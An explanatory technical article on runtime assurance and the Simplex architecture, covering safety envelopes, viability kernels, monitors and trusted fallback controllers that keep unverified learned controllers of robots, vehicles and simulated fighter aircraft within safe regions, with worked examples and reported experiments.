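# Safety envelopes and runtime assurance: bounding a learned system instead of specifying all its behaviour

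## Bounding a system instead of specifying it

Runtime assurance is a way to keep a machine safe while unverified software controls it. A monitor checks the machine as it runs and passes on the software's commands only while it can show that the machine will stay inside a specified region, called the safe region or safety envelope. When a command fails that check, a simpler, trusted controller takes over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists uses in road vehicles, walking robots, spacecraft, robot arms and air traffic control, and describes a system that pulls fighter aircraft out of dives when the pilot has lost consciousness.

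The method interests people who work with neural networks because they have not managed to write down everything a learned system should do, and an envelope seems to make the task easier. The designer writes down what must never happen and leaves the rest to training.

### The specification problem

Suppose engineers train a warehouse robot to carry as many parcels per hour as possible from the shelves to a loading dock. The instruction is precise, but the robot can satisfy it while taking corners so tightly that staff have to jump aside and dropping glassware onto the dock from shoulder height. If the engineers add penalties for near misses and breakages, the robot may stand still whenever a person is in sight and leave fragile parcels on the shelf. Each added penalty leaves gaps of its own. The specification problem is the difficulty of stating precisely what a system should do, so that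 meeting the statement gives people what they wanted.

Verification determines whether a system meets its requirements, and validation determines whether it meets its users' needs. Hobbs and colleagues phrase these questions as "Did we build the system right?" and "Did we build the right system?" The robot that drops glassware passes verification against its parcels-per-hour requirement but fails validation, and better programming would not have helped. In the Project on Diverse Software, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote the same simple protection program for a nuclear reactor. Testing the programs against one another revealed seven faults, all caused by omissions and ambiguities in the written requirements.

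### States, commands and two kinds of requirement

Control engineers describe a machine by its state, a list of numbers that describes its condition at one moment. For the warehouse robot these might be position, heading, speed and load. A command is what the software sends to the motors at each step, and a controller is a rule that takes the state and returns a command. The robot's behaviour comes from repeating one step, in which the controller chooses a command u based on the present state x, and the physics F then determines the next state, x⁺ = F(x, u).

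A learned component is a controller or planner produced by training, usually a neural network. Its behaviour depends on a great many numerical weights, which an engineer cannot check line by line against a list of requirements. Hobbs and colleagues note that such systems are often too complex for rigorous guarantees. Testing is a poor substitute where the standard is high. Commercial aviation standards require evidence about every failure more likely than "extremely improbable", about one in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would have to fly for more than 100,000 years to accumulate a billion hours.

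Requirements on behaviour over time also divide into safety properties and liveness properties. A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, such as "the robot never hits a person". Any violation can be observed after finitely many steps, and nothing the robot does afterwards can undo it. A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as "every parcel eventually reaches the dock". No finite observation can refute it, since the parcel might still arrive later. Leslie Lamport brought the two terms into the study of programs in 1977, and in 1985 Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every property of a program's execution is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

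A safety property can sound like a requirement that something good should happen. "The parcel arrives within ten minutes" is a safety property because, if the parcel has not arrived after ten minutes, the requirement has already been violated.

Runtime assurance deals with safety properties, which are requirements that something never happen. The hope is that the requirements whose violation would do the most harm take this form, and that there are few of them. The obvious drawback is that safety properties don't require the system to do anything useful, so a robot that never leaves its charger satisfies them all.

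### From factory upgrades to neural networks

The idea came from work on software upgrades rather than machine learning. In the 1990s Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute were looking for a way to change the software of a factory or a weapons system without stopping it. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a research department that had found a way to improve a plant's yield and demonstrated it on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the control programs had left the company and the last attempt to modify them had taken the whole process down.

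The standard protection against computer faults is to have several machines vote on each output, but this complicates software upgrades. If engineers upgrade one machine in three, the other two outvote it whenever its output differs, so the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the two faulty machines can outvote the correct one. Sha and colleagues called this the upgrade paradox.

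Sha and colleagues stopped requiring identical outputs. Two controllers could issue different commands every time, so long as both met a common set of requirements, just as infant formula and mother's milk differ but both meet an infant's basic nutritional needs. The common requirements could then be modest. Sha and colleagues divided the states of a plant into operational states, mishap states that bring damage or injury, and hazardous states that are neither. Safety specifications had to exclude the mishap states. Separate performance specifications covered how quickly the plant responded and how closely it tracked its targets.

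They named the result the Simplex architecture. It has an unverified controller, a trusted fallback controller, and a monitor that switches between them. They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced upright on a cart, which falls unless the cart keeps correcting. They invited audiences to rewrite the control software while the pendulum was running and to add any bugs they liked, and they reported that control could get better but not worse. They gave no count of trials, though an audience trying to break the system is a fair test of a claim about arbitrary bugs. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the scheme to a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing.

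Sha (2001), in *Using simplicity to control complexity*, turned the engineering trick into a general argument about where reliability comes from. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of reading-group slides on Sha's paper, sets out the model behind it. The probability that a program runs for a time t without failing is

R = e^(−kCt/E)

where C is the program's logical complexity (roughly, how many cases someone has to check to verify it), E is the effort spent on developing it, and k is a constant. Complexity breeds bugs, effort removes them, and effort is finite. Now take a fixed budget and divide it among three teams, whose programs will vote. Each program gets a third of the effort and so has three times the failure rate. By Foo's account a single program with the whole budget does better nearly all the time. Working the formula through gives a more qualified answer: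 three programs come out ahead once the single program's reliability passes about 96 percent, which is where a safety engineer would want to be. But that result assumes that the three fail independently of one another, and no method exists to ensure it.

Reducing C works without any such assumption. For the same effort, a component with a tenth of the complexity has a tenth of the failure rate. Sha concluded that a robust system needs a simple and reliable core to secure its critical functions, and that the rest can be as complicated as its builders like. In 2001, Sha already cited neural networks as an example of the hard-to-verify technology that such a core would make usable. Phan (2019) built on Sha's design to handle neural networks, and called the result the Neural Simplex Architecture.

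### Sorting with a program nobody trusts

Sha's favourite illustration is sorting a list, where correctness is critical and speed is only desirable. Bubble sort, which repeatedly passes through the list and swaps neighbours that are out of order, is short enough to prove correct, but it needs on the order of n² steps for n items. Faster algorithms need on the order of n log n steps but are harder to get right.

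In a later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha supposes that engineers have a verified bubble sort and a much faster program that they cannot verify. To use the fast program safely, they run each program in its own virtual machine, so that faults in one cannot corrupt the other. The fast program can access the list only through a small verified object, which lets it rearrange items but not modify, add or delete them. A timer sets a limit based on the fast program's expected speed. If the program finishes in time, the verified object checks in one pass whether the list is in order, and if so the system returns it. If the program is late or the list is out of order, the bubble sort sorts the list instead.

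For a million items, the check takes about a million comparisons, a good fast sort about twenty million, and a bubble sort up to 500 billion. Checking therefore takes much less work than sorting, and if the fast program fails, the only loss is time.

The scheme fails without the rule against altering items. "Sorted" means that the items are in order and that they are the same items as before. A program that replaced the list with a row of zeros would pass the order check, since zeros are in order. The single pass through the list checks the order, and the restriction on what the program can do to the list keeps the items the same, so no check for missing items is necessary. An engineer who forgot that half of the requirement would have a verified system and the wrong result, which is a small example of the specification problem. The timer also covers a requirement that the order check misses.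 "The program eventually finishes" is a liveness property, and a monitor can never observe it fail because the program might still finish later. A deadline replaces it with a safety property that the monitor can enforce.

The 2001 version of the example was even simpler. According to Foo, it passes the fast program's output straight to the bubble sort. The bubble sort needs only a single pass if the list is already sorted correctly and sorts it otherwise, so the trusted program also serves as the checker.

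Sha points out that the later system is provably correct with any sorting component, even a person sorting by hand. Nobody has to specify how the component works or even understand it. The bubble sort guarantees a minimum level of performance, which engineers can raise by verifying a faster fallback.

### Commands that nobody can check

In the example so far, anyone can say exactly what a sorted list is and test for one in a single pass. If all tasks were like this, the specification problem would hardly exist.

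Whether a command to push the pendulum's cart slightly to the left is correct depends on the pushes that follow it and on what the designers wanted from the controller. Sha and colleagues observed that these goals conflict, because a fast response calls for strong corrections, but corrections that are too strong can make the system unstable and more sensitive to noise. Two good controllers can therefore send different commands from the same state. To certify a command as correct, a monitor would need a full specification of good control, and if engineers had one, they could have verified the controller against it.

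A badly sorted list does no harm, because the system discards it and still has the original items. But a push on a cart has already happened by the time anyone sees its effect, so the system cannot go back to an earlier state and try again. It has to recover forward, from the state the push left it in.

Sha dealt with both difficulties by arguing that a command of unknown correctness is safe to execute if the resulting state is still within the stability margin, the set of states from which the simple controller can recover. The monitor rejects any command that might lead outside the margin and allows all others. Phan adapts the same test to a neural controller by refusing any action, whatever its purpose, that would lead within one time step to a state from which the fallback controller can no longer guarantee safety.

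This approach applies to more than software. A patient recovering from major surgery may have a pump with a button that releases more morphine. Sha treats the patient as an unverifiable component, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does with the button. His aviation example is the Boeing 777, which has a new and complex normal flight controller. Its secondary controller derives from the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the region where the older laws could keep it stable.

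According to a tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues, proving safety with runtime assurance gets no harder as the unverified controller grows more complex, and engineers don't need to repeat the proof when they change that controller. This could determine whether a neural network can be used at all if its owners retrain it every few weeks. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that runtime assurance should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not substitute for it.

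But someone still has to define the margin. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation written under Sha, calls the Simplex architecture useless for any problem whose functions do not divide into a minimal set and a desired set. Where they do, the designer must write three sets of safety requirements. In her example of a model car on a walled track, the system must know the car's position to within 0.25 metres, the simple controller must keep the car 0.5 metres from the wall, and the complex controller must keep it 0.75 metres away. These requirements are far less than a description of good driving, and they leave the complex controller free to drive in any style its designers can train into it. Like any other requirements, though, they can be wrong or incomplete. A flawless proof that the car keeps its distance would not reveal that half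 a metre was too little, or that the track had some hazard other than the wall. How much of the specification problem does an envelope avoid, and how much does it only move into the definition of the margin?

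## Safe states and states from which harm can still be avoided

In Crenshaw's example, a model car must stay at least half a metre from a wall. The car obeys this rule when it is parked 0.6 metres away. It also obeys the rule when it is 0.6 metres away and driving at the wall too fast to stop in time, although it will then break the rule whatever its controller does. A monitor that checked only whether the car was obeying the rule now would leave the learned component in control until no fallback could help. The monitor must check whether the car can keep obeying the rule, which depends on the car's speed as well as its distance from the wall.

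### The constraint set

Hobbs and colleagues write each safety rule as a function φ of the state x. The function is zero or positive when the state obeys the rule and negative when it does not. The constraint set C contains the states that break no safety rule at this moment. With M rules,

C = {x : φ₁(x) ≥ 0, …, φ_M(x) ≥ 0}

One of their examples is a pair of aircraft in formation at the same altitude, which must never come within 30 metres of each other. The state has eight numbers, two for each aircraft's position and two for its velocity, and φ is the distance between the aircraft minus 30. Because φ does not depend on the velocities, a wingman 31 metres from the leader is in the constraint set even if it is closing too fast for any turn, climb or dive to keep it outside the 30 metres.

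Roboticists call the worst of these states inevitable collision states. The paper that introduced the term, *Inevitable collision states*, defines them as states from which a collision eventually occurs no matter what trajectory the robot follows. According to Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, whether a robot can still avoid a collision depends on its state, its dynamics (the way the state can change), and its actuation limits, such as the largest force or steering rate its motors can deliver. A rule about distance covers only part of the robot's state and leaves out its dynamics and actuation limits.

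Requiring the controller to stay inside the constraint set at every step does not prevent failure, because the controller may reach a state where no command satisfies the requirement. According to *Safe Value Functions* (2021), this is why failure is often hard to avoid even when it is easy to define.

### Invariance and the viability kernel

A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if the system, once it starts in the set and follows that controller, never leaves. In the notation of the previous section, where x⁺ = F(x, u) is the next state, a controller π makes a set S forward invariant if

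F(x, π(x)) ∈ S for every x ∈ S

The condition covers only one step, but it keeps the system in S indefinitely, because a step that ends in S means the next one starts there. Forward invariance is a property of a machine together with its controller. For example, the set of states in which a robot stands still inside a room is forward invariant if the controller leaves the motors off, but not if it drives the robot north.

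Control invariance drops the particular controller and requires only that a suitable command exist in each state:

for every x ∈ S there is a u ∈ U with F(x, u) ∈ S

Here U is the set of commands that the actuators can carry out. The restriction to U matters because a car with unlimited braking force could stop from any speed at any distance, so every state short of the wall would be safe.

A safe region is a control-invariant set that lies inside the constraint set. From any state in the region, some available controller can keep the system there, and so within the constraints, for all future time. Invariance alone isn't enough for safety, since the set of all possible states, including crashes, is also invariant. Sha's stability margin is a safe region in which the simple controller can keep the system.

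The viability kernel K is the largest safe region for given dynamics and limits on control. It contains every state in C from which some sequence of commands in U keeps the system in C forever. A largest region always exists, because engineers can merge any two safe regions into a bigger one: each state in the merged region still has the command that kept it in its original part. Every safe region S therefore satisfies

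S ⊆ K ⊆ C

A system whose state is in C but outside K has broken no rule yet, but it is certain to break one. If a monitor enforces a region that extends beyond K, it will sometimes approve a command after which no controller can prevent harm. If it enforces a region smaller than K, it will refuse some harmless commands, a loss of useful behaviour that engineers call conservatism.

Wind, slopes and other influences that nobody commands also affect machines, and engineers group these as a disturbance d. A region is robustly control invariant if each of its states has a command that keeps the system in the region for every disturbance within stated bounds. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025), a paper on controlling a body's orientation, uses a kernel that is robust in this sense as the theoretical limit on what any controller can guarantee.

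### A vehicle and a wall

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the kernel with a vehicle that moves along a line towards a wall. Control engineers call this system a double integrator because the command sets the acceleration, and integrating it twice gives the position. Let x₁ be the vehicle's position, negative on the near side of the wall and 0 at the wall, and let x₂ be its speed towards the wall. The command u is the acceleration towards the wall, between −1 and 1. The only rule is that the vehicle must not pass the wall, which means −x₁ ≥ 0. The constraint set therefore contains every position up to and including the wall, at any speed.

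Under full braking, with u = −1, a vehicle with speed x₂ needs x₂ units of time to stop and covers a distance of x₂²/2. The distance available is −x₁. The vehicle can stop in time if x₂²/2 is no more than −x₁, which after doubling both sides becomes

h(x) = −2x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0, when x₂ > 0

If x₂ is zero or negative, the vehicle is stationary or moving away, so it only has to be on the near side. Together these conditions define the viability kernel.

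At 8 units from the wall, h equals 16 − x₂², so the speed limit is 4. The table shows the result of braking as hard as possible from that distance, first with the brakes as described and then with brakes half as strong.

| Speed at 8 units | Stopping distance, full-strength brakes | Result | Stopping distance, half-strength brakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | stops 3.5 units short | 9 | hits the wall at speed 1 |
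| 4 | 8 | stops just at the wall | 16 | hits the wall at speed 2.8 |
| 5 | 12.5 | hits the wall at speed 3 | 25 | hits the wall at speed 4.1 |

At speed 5 with full-strength brakes, the vehicle takes two units of time to reach the wall. Throughout that time, it has hit nothing and is in the constraint set, even though the crash is certain.

The stopping-distance argument shows that the region is safe. Showing that it is the whole kernel also requires looking at how h can change. While the vehicle approaches the wall, h changes at the rate −2x₂(1 + u). Since u can't go below −1, the rate is never positive. Full braking holds h constant, and any weaker command lowers it. If h is already negative, it stays negative throughout the approach. No controller can then stop the vehicle before the wall, because at rest h equals −2x₁, which is negative only beyond the wall.

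Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so the strip of hopeless states in front of the wall is half a unit deep at speed 1 and 12.5 units deep at speed 5. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of a textbook on planning, describes the same pattern in general: the hopeless states are almost the same as the obstacles at low speeds and spread far beyond the obstacles as speed rises. A fixed margin of half a unit would protect this vehicle only up to speed 1.

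### The same rule with weaker brakes

Derajić works the same example with the strength of the brakes as a variable. If the largest acceleration is ū, the stopping distance is x₂²/(2ū), and the highest safe speed at a distance D is √(2ūD). At D = 8, this speed is again 4 when ū = 1, but about 2.8 when ū = 0.5. A speed of 3 at 8 units is therefore comfortably safe with the stronger brakes but makes a crash certain with the weaker ones, even though the wall's position and the rule are the same in both cases.

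Suppose engineers compute the region for a dry floor, and the vehicle then brakes half as well on a wet one. The monitor still uses the dry-floor formula, so it allows a speed of 3, and the vehicle hits the wall. The proof that the region is invariant is valid, but only for a vehicle that brakes as it does on a dry floor. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model become invalid when the real system deviates from it significantly.

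A robust region allows for some of this in advance. If a slope or a gust can add up to 0.5 to the vehicle's acceleration towards the wall, the engineers can count on only half of the braking, and the limit at 8 units is again 2.8. The vehicle will then drive more slowly than necessary when there is no gust. The engineers also have to choose the 0.5 bound, and in a stronger gust the vehicle may be unable to stop in time even from a state inside the region.

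### Regions that depend on the fallback

The kernel includes every state from which at least one sequence of commands would keep the system safe. But a system in service has only the fallback that its engineers gave it. If the fallback for the vehicle above were to coast, with u = 0, the safe region would shrink to the states in which the vehicle was standing still or moving away.

Another example from Hobbs and colleagues shows how a reasonable fallback can also leave part of the kernel unused. Their equations describe a vehicle that moves at a constant speed of 1, cannot stop, and can turn by at most one radian per unit of time. Its fallback is to turn left as hard as possible and keep turning, which takes it round a circle with a radius of 1. If x₁ is now its distance from a wall and x₂ its heading, measured anticlockwise from the direction straight away from the wall, the fallback keeps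 it clear whenever

x₁ − sin(x₂) − 1 ≥ 0

A vehicle heading straight for the wall needs 1 unit of room. A vehicle travelling parallel to the wall, with the wall on its left, needs 2 units, because the left turn carries it towards the wall by the full width of the circle. A right turn would need no room. A monitor that can rely only on the left turn therefore has to reject states that are safe for a vehicle that can turn either way.

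### Regions computed in advance

A monitor must be able to tell whether a state is in the safe region. Engineers define an explicit region with a function h before the system runs, such as the formula for the vehicle and the wall. At runtime the monitor computes h for the state and checks its sign, which takes very little computing.

In continuous time, engineers can prove that a proposed region is invariant by examining its boundary, where h = 0, because the state moves continuously and can't leave without crossing it. Under some technical smoothness conditions, it is enough to show that the controller never lets h fall at any point on the boundary. This result is called Nagumo's theorem.

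The wall example is unusual in having a kernel that fits in one line. More often engineers settle for a smaller region with a convenient shape. Hobbs and colleagues take the same double integrator but require both position and speed to stay between −1 and 1, so that the constraint set is a square. Their controller pushes back against displacement and speed, with u = −x₁ − x₂, and they find that the quantity

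V(x) = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²

falls steadily under this controller. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse that fits inside the square, and since V only falls, a system that starts in the ellipse stays there.

The ellipse is a valid safe region, but not the largest one. It covers about 69 percent of the square, while the viability kernel covers about 92 percent. The kernel leaves out only two curved corners, where the vehicle is near one edge and moving towards it too fast. A monitor that enforced the ellipse would refuse about a quarter of the states that it could have allowed. This example is simple, with two state variables and a well-behaved controller. For complex systems with many state variables, Hobbs and colleagues say, the explicit regions that engineers can find may be much smaller than the largest one. The section "Computing the safe region" discusses the work needed to find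 larger regions.

### Regions found by simulation

Alternatively, the region can be defined implicitly as the set of states from which the fallback would succeed. The monitor then tests one state at a time by simulating the fallback from it, so the region never has to be written down.

A simulation has to end at some point, while safety has to last. Engineers close the gap with a backup set B, a small safe region that they can identify beforehand, such as the states in which a ground vehicle is standing still in a safe place. Machines that can't stop need something else, such as a holding circle for an aircraft. The monitor simulates the fallback for a time T and checks that the simulated system stays in the constraint set throughout and is in B at the end. If φᵇ(t; x) denotes the state after running the fallback from x for a time t, the implicit region is

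S = {x : φᵇ(t; x) ∈ C for all t from 0 to T, and φᵇ(T; x) ∈ B}

Because the fallback can keep the system in B indefinitely, a finite simulation establishes safety for all time.

For the vehicle and the wall, B can be the states on the near side with the vehicle at rest or moving away. If the vehicle starts 8 units away at speed 3, a simulation of full braking for 3 units of time leaves it at rest 3.5 units from the wall. That final state is in B, so the starting state passes. If the vehicle starts from the same place at speed 5, it hits the wall in the simulation after 2 units of time, so the starting state fails. Both results are correct, and the monitor does not need the formula for the kernel to get them.

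If the simulation lasts only 2 units of time, the vehicle that started at speed 3 is still moving at speed 1 when it ends. It hasn't reached B, so the monitor rejects the state even though it is safe. In this example, a monitor using a simulation of length T can approve speeds only up to T, however far away the wall is. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that a computer checks the simulated path only at separate moments, so the path could leave the constraint set between two of them. They consider the approximation good enough for most practical purposes, and engineers can use finer steps or a small extra margin where it is not.

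Simulating one fixed fallback can also miss other safe manoeuvres, as with the left turn that needed 2 units of room. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible version, the predictive safety filter, which searches at each step for any plan that obeys the constraints and ends in the backup set. For the turning vehicle, it would find the right turn. However, the monitor must solve an optimisation problem at every step, which for machines with complicated dynamics is much harder than running one simulation.

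The choice between explicit and implicit regions is largely about when to do the computing. An explicit region takes a lot of computing beforehand and very little afterwards, but for a complicated machine the initial computation may be infeasible. The region is also valid only for the surroundings the engineers assumed. If a warehouse robot encounters a pallet in the aisle, its constraint set changes, and so does its kernel. Derajić points out that the standard method takes seconds to minutes to compute a kernel, even for a robot with only a few state variables. With an implicit region, the monitor only has to add the pallet to its simulation.

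Simulation's weakness is that it relies on a forecast of the fallback's path, and Hobbs and colleagues note that forecasts can become more sensitive to noise as they get longer. Engineers can shorten the forecast by finding a larger backup set beforehand, so most implicit schemes contain an explicit region. An explicit check is the limiting case in which the simulation has zero length and the monitor only checks whether the present state is in the known set.

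### What people write and what they have to derive

People write the constraint set. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which is about a system that assists a racing driver, defines failure as leaving the track or touching another car. It treats these failures and the limits on control as parts of the car's operational design domain, the conditions under which the car has to operate safely, and compares that domain to a social contract between the operator, the public and policymakers. Anyone can read a rule like "stay on the track" and argue about it without knowing control theory.

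Engineers derive the safe region from the constraint set, the limits on control and a model of how the machine moves. This leaves people with much less detail to specify. To write the region by hand for the vehicle and the wall, someone would have to guess a speed limit for every distance, and guess again whenever the brakes changed.

Suppose there is a second wall 10 units behind the first. The original fallback was full acceleration away from the front wall, and the original rule let the vehicle keep accelerating after it had stopped and turned back. That fallback now ends in a crash. The designer adds one rule, x₁ + 10 ≥ 0, and the new kernel follows without the designer having to write its limits. At 8 units from the front wall, the vehicle may now reverse at a speed of no more than 2, and the fallback has to bring it to rest and hold it there. But the derivation can't account for a wall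 that the designer forgot, just as Crenshaw's proof couldn't reveal a hazard that nobody had listed.

Someone also has to supply the model, and when other agents are present, it has to cover them as well as the machine. A formula for stopping distance doesn't predict whether a person will step into the aisle. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* extends the computation of kernels to moving obstacles. It states that ensuring safety forever is not possible in general, though its method does so in two special cases. Whoever sets the bounds on how fast people walk or how suddenly they turn is making a specification choice, even if it appears in the model rather than in the list of rules.

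Deriving the region can also reveal, before the system runs, that its requirements can't all be met. Suppose a designer requires the vehicle to stay within 8 units of the wall, on the near side, and always to move towards it at a speed of at least 1. Many states satisfy both requirements at a given moment, but every one of them leads to a violation within 8 units of time, so the viability kernel is empty. *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (2018) applies the same test to the automatic dosing of an anaesthetic, where an empty kernel means that no permitted input can meet the safety specification. No monitor or fallback can help when the kernel is empty, so the designers have to relax a requirement or widen the limits on control.

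## How a monitor and a fallback keep an unverified controller in bounds

Once the safe region is known, the Simplex architecture uses a monitor and a fallback to keep the machine inside it. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) still propose this arrangement for vehicles and drones whose software now includes large language models.

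### One control cycle

Hobbs and colleagues write the cycle as a short algorithm. The sensors measure the current state x, and the learned component proposes a command û. The monitor uses its model of the machine to predict the next state, x̂ = F(x, û). If x̂ is in the safe region S, the monitor passes û to the motors. Otherwise, the motors receive the fallback's command. The machine moves, and the cycle repeats from the new state.

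A machine that starts in S never leaves it. The monitor passes a command only after checking that the next state is in S. If it rejects the command, the machine is still in S, and the engineers have proved that the fallback's command keeps it there. This argument doesn't depend on how the learned component produced its command.

If engineers have no formula for S, the monitor can simulate the fallback, as the previous section described. The simulation has to start from x̂ rather than x, because the fallback must still be able to save the machine after the proposed command takes effect.

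In one of the tutorial's examples, the vehicle from the previous section starts at rest 1.75 units from the wall. The controller always commands full acceleration, and the monitor checks the command every 0.1 units of time. The monitor passes every command for the first 1.3 units of time. The vehicle is then 0.905 units from the wall at a speed of 1.3, and it needs 0.845 units to stop. One more step of acceleration would leave it 0.77 units from the wall when it needs 0.98 to stop, so the monitor rejects the command and the fallback brakes.

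Suppose the monitor checked only whether the next state was on the near side of the wall. It would keep passing commands until 1.8 units of time, when the vehicle is 0.13 units from the wall and needs 1.62 units to stop. Even with full braking from then on, the vehicle would hit the wall at a speed of about 1.7. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, attribute this to inertia. Looking one step ahead is enough only if the monitor checks that the next state is in the safe region, not merely that it satisfies the rules.

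Sometimes the monitor can't predict exactly where a command will lead. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, list two alternatives. The monitor can compute every state that the machine might reach within one step and refuse the command if any of them is outside S. Or engineers can shrink S by the furthest that the state could move in one step, and bring in the fallback whenever the machine is outside the smaller region. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar buffer, in which the fallback acts once h falls below a small positive number ε. (Their printed formula has the inequality the wrong way round, but their explanation is clear.)

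### Giving control back

In the wall example, the fallback brakes for 1.1 units of time, until the vehicle is 0.08 units from the wall at a speed of 0.2. The vehicle could then accelerate for one more step and still have just enough room to stop. An unlatched monitor returns control as soon as the danger condition clears, so it allows one step of acceleration and then blocks the next command. Control keeps switching between the controller and the fallback as long as the controller commands acceleration. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter, and warn that it can wear out actuators and make passengers uncomfortable.

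A latched monitor leaves the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a set time passing, the machine reaching a particular configuration, or a human operator's decision. The system that pulls fighter aircraft out of dives is latched, and holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. According to Phan and colleagues, early versions of Simplex disabled the unverified controller after one bad command, and it stayed disabled until somebody re-enabled it by hand.

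The safety argument holds with either kind of switching, since the fallback can keep the machine in S for any length of time. The choice does affect how smoothly the machine runs and how much of its task it completes.

### When nobody has verified the fallback either

The argument so far relies on a fallback that engineers have proved safe, which Mehmood and colleagues point out can be hard to get. If the machine's dynamics and constraints are linear, engineers can compute one by a standard method, but no direct method exists for nonlinear machines. The need for a proof also makes it hard to use a neural network as the fallback, however well it performs.

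Their Black-Box Simplex architecture avoids the problem by verifying individual plans while the machine runs. A plan here is a finite list of commands, the last of which the machine repeats forever. A plan is permanently safe from a given state if carrying it out from there would never break a safety rule, whatever disturbances occur within the stated bounds. The monitor stores one permanently safe plan at all times, and each cycle has five steps:

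1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. A backup planner proposes a plan that starts with that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the proposed plan is permanently safe from the present state. If it is, it replaces the stored plan. If not, the stored plan remains.
4. The monitor sends the first command of the stored plan to the machine and deletes it from the list, unless it is the only command left.
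5. The machine moves to its next state.

The safety theorem requires only a permanently safe plan at the start and a monitor that never accepts a plan that isn't permanently safe. The proof is by induction. Suppose the stored plan is permanently safe from the present state. The monitor can replace it only with another permanently safe plan, so either way the next command leads to a state that breaks no rule. The remaining commands are permanently safe from that state, because the monitor has already checked them as part of the plan. The stored plan is therefore permanently safe at the next step too, and so at every later one.

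The proof does not depend on the quality of the main controller or the planner. If either produces nonsense or gets stuck and produces nothing, or if the check takes too long, the machine continues with the stored plan.

But a monitor could satisfy this theorem by rejecting every plan it receives. In one of the experiments below, the robots start at rest and their first stored plan is to stay where they are. A monitor that rejected everything would keep them there forever, in perfect safety. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, about transparency, meaning that the main controller keeps control when it deserves to. It has three conditions:

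- Every command that the main controller proposes is recoverable, so that at least one permanently safe plan starts with it.
- The planner finds such a plan whenever one exists.
- The monitor accepts every permanently safe plan and no others.

Under these conditions, a plan always exists, the planner finds one, and the monitor accepts it. The machine then carries out the plan's first command, which comes from the main controller.

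The safety theorem requires that the monitor never wrongly accept a plan. The transparency theorem also requires that the planner and the monitor never miss a good one. Real planners and monitors do miss some, so experiments have to measure how often they override a reasonable command.

### Robots crossing a circle

In the first experiment, simulated robots start evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 10 units, and each has to reach the opposite side. No two robots may come within 1.7 units of each other. The main controller and the planner both optimise over the next ten steps of 0.3 seconds each. The main controller steers the robots to their targets, while the planner only has to get them out of the circle without a collision. Mehmood and colleagues made both unreliable by cutting the optimisation short.

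In a run with seven robots, the planner produced an unsafe plan at step 11. The monitor rejected it, and the robots followed the stored plan to safety. In a run with twelve robots, where control returned to the main controller whenever possible, the monitor rejected ten proposals. All twelve reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units to each other.

The monitor judged a plan permanently safe if the robots stayed at least 1.7 units apart throughout it and the straight lines ahead of them did not cross at its end. As described, the second condition is too weak. Two robots approaching each other on parallel tracks one unit apart would meet it, because their paths never cross, but they would pass much closer than 1.7 units. This flaw is unlikely to have mattered in the experiment, where the planner sent robots away from one another. But the safety theorem is supposed to cover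 any planner, including one that produces such a near miss. The theorem is correct, but its guarantee applies only if the monitor's test is also correct.

### Fifteen aircraft and 1,500 feet

The second experiment uses a detailed simulation of F-16 fighters, with 16 state variables for each aircraft. The aircraft start on a circle, facing its centre, and fly at 807 feet per second. The main controller sends each one straight across, so they would all meet in the middle. The monitor makes a decision every two seconds and has to keep every pair at least 1,500 feet apart. Its first stored plan has all the aircraft fly in clockwise circles forever.

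The planner uses neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original system stored its advice in a table of hundreds of gigabytes, which researchers compressed into networks that advise an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly. It was reasonable to distrust the networks here because nobody had proved the original system correct, the compression lost information, and most analysis of the system had covered only two aircraft. The advice also assumes that an aircraft turns at once, but an F-16 has to roll first.

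Mehmood and colleagues compared these networks on their own with the same networks inside Black-Box Simplex.

| Aircraft | Diameter of circle | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 ft | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 70,000 ft | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | 90,000 ft | two aircraft collide | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on wide detours. Black-Box Simplex let them fly much closer to the main controller's straight paths, a practical example of transparency. With fifteen aircraft, the group flew in a pattern like a roundabout, although nobody had programmed it to.

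The test for permanent safety is better here than in the robot experiment. A plan has to end with every aircraft nearly level and the distance between every pair growing for several seconds. If two aircraft fly straight at constant speeds and their separation is growing, they never come closer again.

In another case, with seven aircraft, the networks alone let two aircraft come within 277 feet of each other. The researchers ran Black-Box Simplex with required separations of 1,500, 1,000 and 500 feet, and it avoided collisions each time. They changed the required separation by editing one number in the monitor, whereas changing it in the original system would have meant recomputing the table of advice and retraining the networks.

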